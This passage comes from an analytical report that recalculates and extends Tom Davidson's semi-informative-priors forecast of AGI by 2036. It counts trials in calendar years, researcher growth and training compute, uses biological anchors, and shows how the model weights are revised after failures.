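- about 22,400 researchers published in 2019, which implies growth of 13% a year if there were ten in 1956;
- a study by the Chinese company Tencent counted 200,000 people in 2017, which implies 17% on the same assumption.

These counts measure different things. The number of papers can grow because each researcher publishes more, and conferences also attract students, recruiters and investors. The last two figures depend on the guess that there were ten researchers in 1956. If there were a hundred, the 13% would become 9%. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the lowest growth rate on the list gives a forecast of 3.2% and the highest gives 11%.

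Newer statistics have not removed the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still tracks the field through publications, conference attendance, patents, and authors and inventors. Its accompanying page, *Research and Development*, reports an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, but this reflects where they work rather than how many there are. The page also shows AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rising from almost none in 2011 to 5.58 million in 2025, a count that cannot reasonably be used to measure the research workforce.

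The uncertainty about recent growth matters less than one might expect, because a hiring surge takes time to affect the total. Suppose the number of researchers grows at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. In a note to Davidson's report, Open Philanthropy explains that total research then grows more slowly than 16% for some years, because it includes all the earlier work. With 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is almost the same as if growth had been 16% from the start, 9.7% in both cases.

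For a forecast made at the end of 2026, steady 11% growth in the number of researchers gives a 5.0% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6% when counting years. If growth had changed at the end of 2020 and stayed at the new rate, the chance would be 3.0% with 3% growth and 7.9% with 21% growth.

People join a field because it seems to be succeeding. Davidson points out that the recent influx of researchers is therefore evidence of progress, which none of his units takes into account. An isolated forecaster who read that the field had doubled in size could reasonably raise the estimate a little, though researchers also join a field for the money or because it is fashionable.

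### When growth stops

The number of human researchers cannot grow at these rates forever. If it grew from 22,000 by 12.9% a year until 2100, there would be 360 million AI researchers, about 5% of today's world population. Davidson expects the number to level off before the end of the century.

Once the number of researchers stops growing, trials become steadily rarer, because each further 1% of total research takes longer than the last. The distribution therefore has a much heavier tail than with calendar years. If the number of researchers grows at 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, Davidson gives a 32% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years. The chance is 51% if growth is 4.3%, compared with 3% using calendar years. Counting researchers thus makes a wait of many thousands of years far more likely, even though it also doubles the probability of AGI by 2036. It does not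 raise the chance of a wait of more than 150 years, which is 67% with calendar years, 67% with growth of 4.3%, and 40% with growth of 12.9%.

### When AI systems do the research

According to a note in the report, the forecast of a plateau assumes that nobody uses AI systems to increase the number of effective researchers. If AI systems do some of the research, a count of human researchers understates how much gets done.

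Counting AI systems as researchers too could make a large difference. If research grows at 11% a year until the end of 2026, and AI labour then makes the effective workforce grow at 50% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 5.0% to 12%. If the workforce instead doubles every year, making it about a thousand times larger by 2036, the chance is 20%. These probabilities are modest for such large increases in the workforce, and they depend entirely on measuring research by its percentage growth.

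However, it isn't clear how to count the work that AI systems do. Saying that a system does the work of half a researcher requires judging how good it is at research, and Davidson's forecaster is not supposed to know what AI systems can do. Better tools also make human researchers more productive. In Jones's model, tools from earlier research already raise productivity through φ, so adding them to L as well would count them twice.

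Leaving AI labour inside φ causes a different problem. The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from fields where humans did the research and steady progress required ever more researchers. If AI systems improve AI research enough to raise φ to 1, the derivation of the percentage unit fails and each researcher-year becomes an equal trial again. Davidson rejected that unit because it concentrated probability suddenly, but in this case AI's contribution to research would explain the concentration.

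The definition of AGI limits how much of this could happen before AGI arrives. Research draws on a wide range of cognitive tasks, so an AI system that could replace researchers altogether, at no more than their cost, would already come close to meeting that definition. The cases that matter for the forecast are those where AI systems do some research tasks cheaply and people do the rest. The tasks left to people may then limit how fast the total can grow.

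## What changes when training compute is counted?

Computing power has grown faster than any other input to AI research. The price of a given calculation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and developers began spending far more on their largest systems. Davidson's highest central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036, 15%, comes from counting this growth. Counting researchers gives 8%, and counting years gives 4%.

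### A unit that counts only records

Each trial in this model is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a single AI system. Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but found that harder to measure and forecast, so he used the largest training run as a proxy.

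Davidson justifies the unit with the same argument he gave for researchers, replacing total research with record training compute. Epoch AI points out that the unit also assumes larger training runs are a key driver of AI progress. Davidson's isolated forecaster could not know that, so he treats it as an extra fact the forecaster has been told.

Percentage increases can only be measured from a starting point above zero, so Davidson starts with the compute that $1 bought in 1956, about 650,000 operations, and assumes this was too little for AGI. From there to GPT-3, compute grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude. The fall in price accounts for 11 of these, and the rise in spending from $1 to $4.6 million accounts for the other 6.7.

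### How many doublings of compute equal one of research?

The model also needs a first-trial probability, which here is the chance that 1% more compute will produce AGI. Nobody has an intuition about that chance, so Davidson's first method converts the figure he already has for research. He defines X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that are as likely to produce AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years.

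In Davidson's model, X is the number of doublings of compute that have the same effect as one doubling of research. He takes a rough value from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total research doubled about once in that time. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, and Davidson uses X = 5. He adds that the true value may be higher, because researchers also do things that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture, such as inventing new architectures.

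An ordinary field, growing at 4.3% a year, takes 16.5 years to double its total research. With X = 5, five doublings of compute count as those 16.5 years. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so

one order of magnitude = 3.32 × 16.5/5 = 10.9 ordinary years

The 17.7 orders up to GPT-3 then count as 193 years of failure, three times the number on the calendar. For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that computing becomes another 100 times cheaper and considers two budgets for the largest run. A $100 million run would be 3.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, or 36.5 ordinary years, and a $100 billion run would be 6.3 orders above it, or 69 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the working formula gives

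$100 million: 36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5) = 6.9%

$100 billion: 69/(299 + 193 + 69) = 12%

Davidson's tables list these as 7.0% and 13%, though the table for the larger run is mistakenly headed "$100 million". He gives the two budgets roughly equal weight, which puts the estimate at about 10%.

Starting from $100 instead of $1 would only raise the estimate from 6.9% to 7.2%. There is also some doubt about whether the price fell by 11 orders of magnitude, since a note in the Open Philanthropy copy of the report gives 13.5. Using that figure would lower the estimate from 6.9% to 6.6%.

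### What each value of X implies

X and the first-trial probability have almost the same effect on the forecast. For the smaller budget, the forecast is 4.4% with a first-trial probability of 1/3000 and X = 1, and also with 1/300 and X = 10. Together, the two inputs determine a single quantity, the amount of compute by which AGI had even odds of arriving, as judged in 1956. Davidson does not report this amount, but it is easy to calculate and is a useful check on X.

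| X | Ordinary years per tenfold increase | Even odds of AGI by | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 10^11 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 10^33 FLOP | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10^60 FLOP | 4.4% | 8.1% |

An ordinary laptop can do 10^11 operations in about a second, so X = 1 is far too optimistic. The 25% at the top of Davidson's range for compute relies on even more optimistic assumptions, combining X = 1 with a first-trial probability of 1/100. That gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 40 million operations and a 91% chance by 2020. At the other extreme, 10^60 FLOP is many orders of magnitude more than Davidson's estimate for the whole evolution of animal brains. X = 5 gives a believable number, but partly by luck, since the ImageNet study had nothing to do with how much compute AGI might need.

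Newer measurements of algorithmic progress would raise X. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. If research grows at 11% a year, a threefold annual gain implies X = 10.5, and the forecast falls by more than a third.

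Oddly, faster progress in software lowers the estimated probability of AGI. A high X can mean that AI research is unusually productive or that extra compute is unusually unproductive, but the conversion always treats it as the second. It fixes the value of a doubling of research at what it would be in an ordinary field, so a higher X only lowers the value given to extra compute.

The studies also can't cleanly separate the two inputs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only nine of the 36 innovations it examined needed negligible compute. For the others, the compute used was growing by about 2.5 times a year. Some of the efficiency gains attributed to researchers in calculating X therefore came from giving them more computers, which would make the true X lower than the efficiency figures suggest.

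Even if X is high, compute could have driven most recent progress. If record training compute grows fivefold in a year, it doubles 2.3 times, which at X = 5 is equivalent to 0.46 doublings of research. Research growing at 11% a year adds 0.15 doublings, about a third as much.

That comparison suggests adding the two inputs. In the formula behind X, technology depends on both research and compute, as R^α × C^β, with X equal to α/β. (Open Philanthropy's note gives the ratio as β/α.) Davidson builds a separate model from each input and averages them. Counting both in a single model, with the same assumptions, gives about 10% for the smaller budget and 14% for the larger. Both figures are probably a little high, because ordinary fields also acquire better equipment as they grow, and the 1/300 already includes that effect.

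### Three amounts of compute from biology

Davidson's second method estimates directly how much compute AGI might need, using the brain and its evolution. He admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, and he doesn't literally believe any of the hypotheses involved. He includes them because they give broadly similar results. They rest on three amounts of compute:

- 10^21 FLOP, what a human brain does in two weeks. The first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and developers will have to run it for a couple of weeks to find the bugs.
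- 10^24 FLOP, what a brain does in the 30 years it takes a child to become a fully educated adult.
- 10^41 FLOP, what the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors did in the course of evolution, as estimated by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra.

The first two follow from Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, which could easily be off by an order of magnitude or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* adds that a computer program might use its operations more efficiently than the brain, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, or less efficiently, because much of biology is still beyond human technology.

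The lifetime anchor gives AGI even odds by 10^24 FLOP and counts failures from $1 of computing in 1956. The evolutionary anchor gives it even odds by 10^41 and no chance at all below 10^21, so counting starts there. In both cases, a version of the working formula applies with orders of magnitude in place of years:

chance of AGI within the next t orders = t/(M + n + t)

Here n is the number of orders of magnitude of compute already tried without success, and M is the number from the starting point to even odds. For the evolutionary anchor, M is 20 and n is 2.5 as of GPT-3. The chance of AGI within a further 3.3 orders is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, and within a further 6.3 orders it is 22%. For the lifetime anchor, M is about 18 and n is 17.7. Davidson gets 8.9% and 16% for the same two increases, slightly more than these rounded inputs give.

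The evolutionary anchor gives a higher forecast than the lifetime anchor, even though it puts even odds 17 orders of magnitude further away, because it starts counting failures later. The forecast is higher when the sum of M and n is smaller, and that sum is 22.5 for the evolutionary anchor and nearly 36 for the lifetime anchor. Under the lifetime anchor, AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence lowers the forecast considerably. The evolutionary anchor disregards every failure below 10^21 FLOP, which is nearly all of them.

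One could also combine the late start with the lifetime estimate, but half the probability would then fall in the gap of only three orders of magnitude between them. This gives a 30% to 50% probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this combination as far too confident for such speculative hypotheses.

### An even spread up to evolution

The evolutionary anchor still leaves a 50% chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution did. Many people would find that too pessimistic, since evolution did produce general intelligence. For them, Davidson offers a log-uniform distribution, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 and leaves 20% for AGI needing more than 10^41.

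Spreading the remaining 80% over 20 orders of magnitude gives 4% per order. By 2020, GPT-3 had ruled out two and a half of these orders, which removed about 10% of the probability. Scaling up the rest raised the 4% to about 4.5%. Multiplying this by 3.3 and 6.3 orders gives 15% and 29%, within rounding.

Failure to produce AGI so far has the opposite effect in this model from its effect in the others. The table, which is not from Davidson's report, shows the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI, given how much compute has already been used without producing it.

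| Largest failed run | Research conversion, X = 5 | Evolutionary anchor | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 2.2% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.0% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 1.9% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 10^40 FLOP | 1.6% | 2.5% | 17% |

In the first two models, the chance of success per trial is unknown. Each failure is some evidence that it is low, and the trials may never succeed. The log-uniform forecaster, by contrast, is like someone who is fairly sure they left their keys in one of twenty drawers. Each empty drawer makes it a little more likely that the keys are somewhere else, but it also makes each unopened drawer more likely to hold them.

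So the choice depends on whether evolution sets an upper limit. Human intelligence arose from 10^41 operations in animal brains, but 10^41 operations in a data centre might not produce it. Animals also evolved in a planet-sized environment, which someone would have to simulate or replace. Even if the limit holds, it doesn't justify spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude below it. Imitating evolution may work at full scale but have almost no chance with a billionth of the compute, in which case the lower orders should get less than 4% each.

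### How the models average to 15%

Davidson gives the four models equal weight.

| | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research conversion, X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% | 10% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 18% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| All four | 11% | 20% | 15% |

The two models that count from 1956 average 11%, and the two that start at 10^21 FLOP average about 20%. Most of the difference between the compute and researcher estimates therefore comes from giving half the weight to a late start, which Davidson does not do for his other units. He defends this weighting by arguing that if compute drives progress, AGI plausibly needs at least as much compute as a brain uses.

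The number of virtual successes also matters more with compute than with calendar years, because the models that start in 1956 imply an earlier arrival of AGI, so its absence to date changes their estimates more. Reducing the number from 1 to 0.5 lowers Davidson's central figure for those models from 12% to 9.2%, and his high-end figure from 22% to 13%. After allowing for this, he lowers his central estimate for compute to 13% and puts the range at 2% to 22%.

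### Sixteen years of growth in five

Davidson's conservative budget implied that training compute would rise by 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, but nearly all of that rise happened within about five years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3.

His forecast for the price of computing seems to have been about right. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* cites growth in computing per dollar of around 1.3 times a year, or 1.8 orders of magnitude over 16 years, close to the two he forecast. But he underestimated spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several times what his conservative case allowed for 2036. He had given that case just over half the weight, despite the surge in spending before 2020.

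The estimate of Grok 4's training compute is uncertain because developers rarely publish these numbers. Epoch AI labels many of its recent figures as speculative, and its range for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, almost a factor of ten. This uncertainty makes little difference to the models' forecasts. If Grok 4 had used three times as much compute as estimated, the evolutionary anchor's forecast for the next three orders of magnitude would fall from 10.5% to 10.3%.

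How far the compute record rises from here does matter. The next table applies the same four models from Grok 4 onward, assuming no AGI so far. The calculations are this report's, not Davidson's. The first column assumes that compute grows by three more orders of magnitude by the end of 2036, which is about what remains of Davidson's $100 billion case. The middle column assumes growth of 2.5 times a year. The last assumes fivefold growth every year for eleven years, or 7.7 orders of magnitude.

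| | 3 more orders | 4.4 more orders | 7.7 more orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research conversion, X = 5 | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Lifetime anchor | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Log-uniform | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 23% |

If the $100 billion case is correct, the average chance of AGI by 2036 has halved since 2020, from 20% to 10%, because half of the expected growth has already happened without producing AGI. If growth continues at 2.5 times a year, the average is 14%, almost the same as Davidson's original 15%. The forecast for 2036 can hold steady or rise as the date approaches, because faster growth covers more orders of magnitude and so adds trials before the deadline, whereas in the calendar-year model it can only fall.

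The log-uniform model is the most sensitive to how long growth in training compute lasts. Its forecast ranges from 16% to 40% across the table, partly because the failures since 2020 have raised its chance per order of magnitude from 4.4% to 5.2%. Giving this model more than a quarter of the weight makes the combined forecast depend mainly on how long the growth lasts.

None of these figures counts better algorithms as extra compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does, and concludes that effective compute for pretraining is growing more than tenfold a year. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020 and continues to, the evolutionary anchor gives a probability of about 23% with three more orders of magnitude of physical compute, up from 10%. Counting efficiency seems to suit this anchor better, since 10^41 FLOP was an estimate for evolution, a very inefficient process.

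### Can training runs keep growing fivefold?

The recent growth in training compute is well established. Epoch AI recommends a baseline of four to five times a year, before considering bottlenecks. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve leading models since 2012 and finds slower growth of 3.5 times a year. It also sketches an optimistic case of tenfold growth based on announced construction projects, but notes that one of the largest has shifted partly to leasing and another exists only as an announcement. The *International AI Safety Report* calculates that growth of 5 times a year until 2030 would multiply compute by roughly 3,000. That alone would use up the growth in the first column of the table six years early.

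Continuing this growth until 2036 would be very expensive. If a training run costs $300 million today and computing becomes 1.3 times cheaper each year, a run with three more orders of magnitude of compute would cost about $17 billion in 2036. A run with 7.7 more orders would cost around $840 trillion, several times annual world output. Costs have risen more slowly than this calculation implies, partly because developers have found ways to get more operations out of each chip. On Epoch AI's figures, they rose 2.4 times a year while compute grew about fivefold. If both trends continued for eleven years, the larger run would cost about $5 trillion. That is still so much for a single training run that the last column is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast.

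The practical length of a training run also limits compute. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, the largest runs would reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

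The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The largest run can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. Taking over all the rest would give OpenAI at most 10 times as much compute. Over the long term, the largest run can't grow much faster than the supply of chips, which is the argument for using the middle column.

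However, existing hardware could already provide roughly the next order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, widely used chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second. A nine-month training run at 40% of their combined speed could use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 30 times as much as Grok 4's training used. A new data centre of this size takes about two years to build.

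### When the record stands still

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the leading runs of 2026 slightly lower, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have trained something larger without disclosing it. If they haven't, then under Davidson's definition no trials have taken place since Grok 4 and the chance of AGI arriving in that period was zero.

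That is hard to accept, because the use of compute has kept growing in ways the record doesn't reflect. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP will exist by the start of 2027, but the unit counts thirty such models the same as one. Developers also use compute to let a finished system work longer on each problem, which improves its answers but adds nothing to the training total.

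Model size has also become a poorer guide to quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that it lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had made. The article describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find good training methods before they commit to a long run. Davidson's unit does not count those experiments, however much compute they use in total, unless one of them breaks the record for training compute.

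The lifetime anchor has a related difficulty. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as a brain uses in 30 years (about 10^24 FLOP), and Grok 4 isn't AGI. This could mean that 10^24 FLOP is much too low an estimate of what AGI requires, or only that existing learning algorithms are worse than the brain's. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* points out that nobody knows how the brain's algorithm works, so nobody can use it yet. If the second explanation is right, AGI could arrive without a new compute record, as soon as someone finds a better algorithm.

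Davidson's preferred unit, total compute used in AI research, would avoid some of these problems because it would count the experiments and the thirty similar models, and would keep rising when the record does not. It would also grow more smoothly, perhaps by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year if research keeps a constant share of the world's capacity. Over eleven years, it would grow by 4.4 to 5.7 orders of magnitude. With X = 5, and assuming that the total has risen by about as many orders of magnitude since 1956 as the record has, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8% to 11%.

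## How are the separate estimates combined into one forecast?

For AGI by 2036, Davidson's central estimates are 4% from counting years, 8% from counting researchers, and 13% to 15% from counting compute. He doesn't think any one of these units is clearly right. Counting researchers or compute uses more information about the effort behind AI, but the arguments for doing so are more speculative, and he finds these two considerations about equally strong. Weighting the three units equally gives 8%, about the same as his final forecast.

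The models assign different probabilities to past outcomes as well as future ones, which a plain average doesn't take into account. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting years gives an 82% chance of 64 years without AGI. Counting compute with the lifetime anchor gives only about a 50% chance of the same outcome. A forecaster should give less weight to a model that assigned a low probability to what happened. A set of weights over models, revised in this way, is called a hyperprior.

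### Revising the weights

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain why the weights need revision. A hidden coin toss determined how the button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is therefore 40.5%. Suppose you press the button and hear nothing. Silence was more likely after tails (99%) than after heads (20%), so your weight on heads should fall from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press should fall to 14%.

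Davidson first thought that updating the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose you repeatedly press a button that may make a sound. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound; under the other, the button is dead. If you always keep half your weight on each theory, you give at least a 50% chance to never hearing a sound. But you also give every press a 25% chance of making one, so the chance of a sound within three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, which is more than the 50% maximum implied by your first belief. Someone could use this contradiction to sell you a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

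For AGI, take equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, with yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success. Their chances of 64 failures in a row are

from 1/100: 99/163 = 0.607

from 1/1000: 999/1063 = 0.940

and the revised weight on 1/100 is its share of the total, 0.607/(0.607 + 0.940), or 39%. The other 61% goes to 1/1000. The forecast for 2036 falls from 5.2% with fixed weights to 4.4%. The table gives Davidson's results for this and three other combinations.

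| Equal initial weights on | Weights after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

Revising the weights matters much more when 1/10 is added as a starting value. The 64 failures had only a 12% chance of occurring under that value, so its weight falls from a third to 7.4%. It still implies an 18% chance of AGI by 2036, but it adds 1.3 percentage points to the forecast instead of 6.

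When all the models use the same unit, combining them is the same calculation as before. Each first-trial probability corresponds to a beta distribution over p, and a weighted set of them is a single distribution with a more complicated shape. Spreading weight over several first-trial probabilities therefore represents uncertainty about how hard AGI is, which the number of virtual successes already represents. Using both makes the estimate fall faster with each failure. Davidson finds that about 0.2 extra virtual successes would cancel the difference.

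He also tested pairs of models with different units, giving half the initial weight to calendar years at 1/300. The most optimistic compute model (X = 1) drops from 50% to 23%, which lowers the pair's forecast from 13% to 8.3%. The central researcher model only drops to 44%, and the forecast barely moves. The evolutionary anchor gains weight because it ignores nearly all the failures. Its gain is small, though, since even a model that had been certain of failure could only rise from 50% to 55% against calendar years. (Davidson's table puts the evolutionary anchor at 55%, but it did have some failures to account for, and its share should be about 52%.)

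### The possibility that AGI is impossible

All the models so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if the inputs keep growing. Davidson therefore adds one in which every trial has no chance of success. This model was certain that the field would fail, so its weight can only rise until someone builds AGI. If it starts at 20% and the other 80% goes to a first-trial probability of 1/300, its weight in 2020 is

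0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.824) = 23%

The remaining 77% still implies a 4.2% chance by 2036, so the combined forecast is 3.2%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | Weight on impossibility in 2020, from 20% | AGI by 2036, with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
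| 1/20 | 16% | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |

In the last column, the forecast rises with the first-trial probability and then falls. Writing B for N − 1, the combined forecast is

12.8B/((B + 80)(B + 12.8))

which peaks at B = 32, a first-trial probability of 1/33, where it is 8.2%. Nobody who starts with 20% on impossibility can end up higher by counting years from 1956 with one virtual success. Starting with 10% only raises this ceiling to 11%.

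Davidson distrusts starting values as high as 1/10 because of the 67% in the bottom row. Humans show that general intelligence can exist, and most experts think AGI is feasible, so 64 years without AGI do not seem enough to make it twice as likely to be impossible as possible. He thinks this counts strongly against values above 1/20, but only weakly against values between 1/100 and 1/20.

However, the argument works only if the initial weight on impossibility is large. If that weight starts at 2%, a first-trial probability of 1/10 raises it only to 14%, which is hardly absurd. The facts that make 67% implausible also make 20% look high, at least if "impossible" is meant literally. Davidson uses the word more loosely, and he raised the weight in his final forecasts to cover the view that AGI requires so many separate achievements that a century of work has almost no chance of completing them.

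Adding this model may also be a reason to raise the first-trial probability. The value of 1/300 came from a judgment that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years. If there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, keeping that overall 25% requires a chance of about 31% in the cases where it is possible, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/221. The forecast is then 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%.

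### The low, central and high forecasts

Davidson combines the models three times, with these inputs.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | 1956, except for the evolutionary anchor | 2000 for years and researchers; late for half the compute weight |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
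| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researchers | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

(An appendix lists 11% growth for the high case, but that gives about 17%, and only 16% growth reproduces the 18%.)

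He set the weights by intuition, aiming for those a forecaster would have chosen before seeing any failures. A model should therefore not start with a low weight merely because it implied that AGI would probably exist by now. Choosing weights this way is difficult in 2021, for the reason Sempere gave about the first-trial probability.

Davidson reports the central result as 7.3% in a footnote, 7.5% in his final table and 8.0% elsewhere. Recalculating it from his inputs gives 7.4%.

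| Model | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researchers | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, research conversion | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
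| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The compute models start with 30% of the weight but account for more than half of the forecast. The evolutionary anchor alone accounts for more than a third of the forecast, although it is one of the hypotheses Davidson says he does not literally believe. Revising the weights barely changes this forecast, which would be 7.6% with the original weights.

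The central forecast of 7.4% also shifts when other inputs are changed one at a time. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 lowers it to 4.8%, and 1/100 raises it to 10%. Dividing the weight on compute between years and researchers lowers it to 5.1%. Assuming a $100 billion training run raises it to 8.8%, and removing the possibility that AGI is impossible raises it to 8.5%. Davidson calculates that using half a virtual success instead of one lowers it by 0.7 points. Counting years and researchers from 2000 changes it by less than a point. The high forecast reaches 18% only by combining nearly all the optimistic choices, and Davidson calls both the high and low forecasts quite extreme for that reason.

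For the forecasts to 2100, Davidson also assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year, the ordinary rate, and that spending on the largest training run stays constant while the price of computing halves every two and a half years. With this slower growth, the central forecast rises only about 12 percentage points between 2036 and 2100. According to Epoch AI, the combined distribution gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

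### What can past failure justify?

Davidson's blog post *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which accompanied the full report, claims that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out forecasts above 15% of AGI by 2036 but does not justify one below 5%. He says that within his framework, a forecast as low as 1% comes mainly from believing, before anyone tried to build AGI, that it would be very difficult.

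Under the two models in Davidson's low forecast, the chances of no AGI from 1956 to 2020 were 94% and 90%, so updating on that outcome barely changes their weights. The same inputs would have given a forecaster in 1956 a 1.5% chance of AGI within 16 years, and 64 years of failure lower that only to 1.3%. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would take 315 years of failure to halve the original 16-year forecast.

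The 5% limit has an exception. The forecaster who was 80% confident in Laplace's rule and 20% confident that AGI is impossible would have given AGI a 75% chance of arriving in the first 16 years, but only about a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 after the failures. Nearly all of that fall comes from the failures. This forecaster thought AGI was either easy or impossible. If half of the 80% had gone to a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead, that possibility would now have 62% of the weight, and the forecast would be 2.8%. So a very low forecast requires either a low first-trial probability or a belief that leaves little room for AGI being hard but achievable.

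A commenter on Davidson's forum post questioned whether the failures are evidence. If AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it, so any forecaster alive in 2020 could have seen only failures. One reply is that the forecaster was more likely to be alive if AGI is hard to build. At 1/300, the objection matters little, because ignoring the failures would add less than one percentage point to the calendar-year forecast.

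### Ruling out AGI by 2025

The isolated forecaster gives AGI some chance of arriving in 2021 and in each of the next few years. Someone who followed AI at the time might have ruled out such an early arrival. Davidson suggests that such a person add to the model the assumption that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2025, which lowers his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The revision leaves Davidson's 2021 assumptions about growth unchanged. The number of researchers grows at 11% a year, computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036, and the largest training run that year costs $1 billion. Recalculating the central forecast with steady growth in every input gives 5.0%. Davidson's figure is lower, probably because he expected much of the rise in spending to come before 2025.

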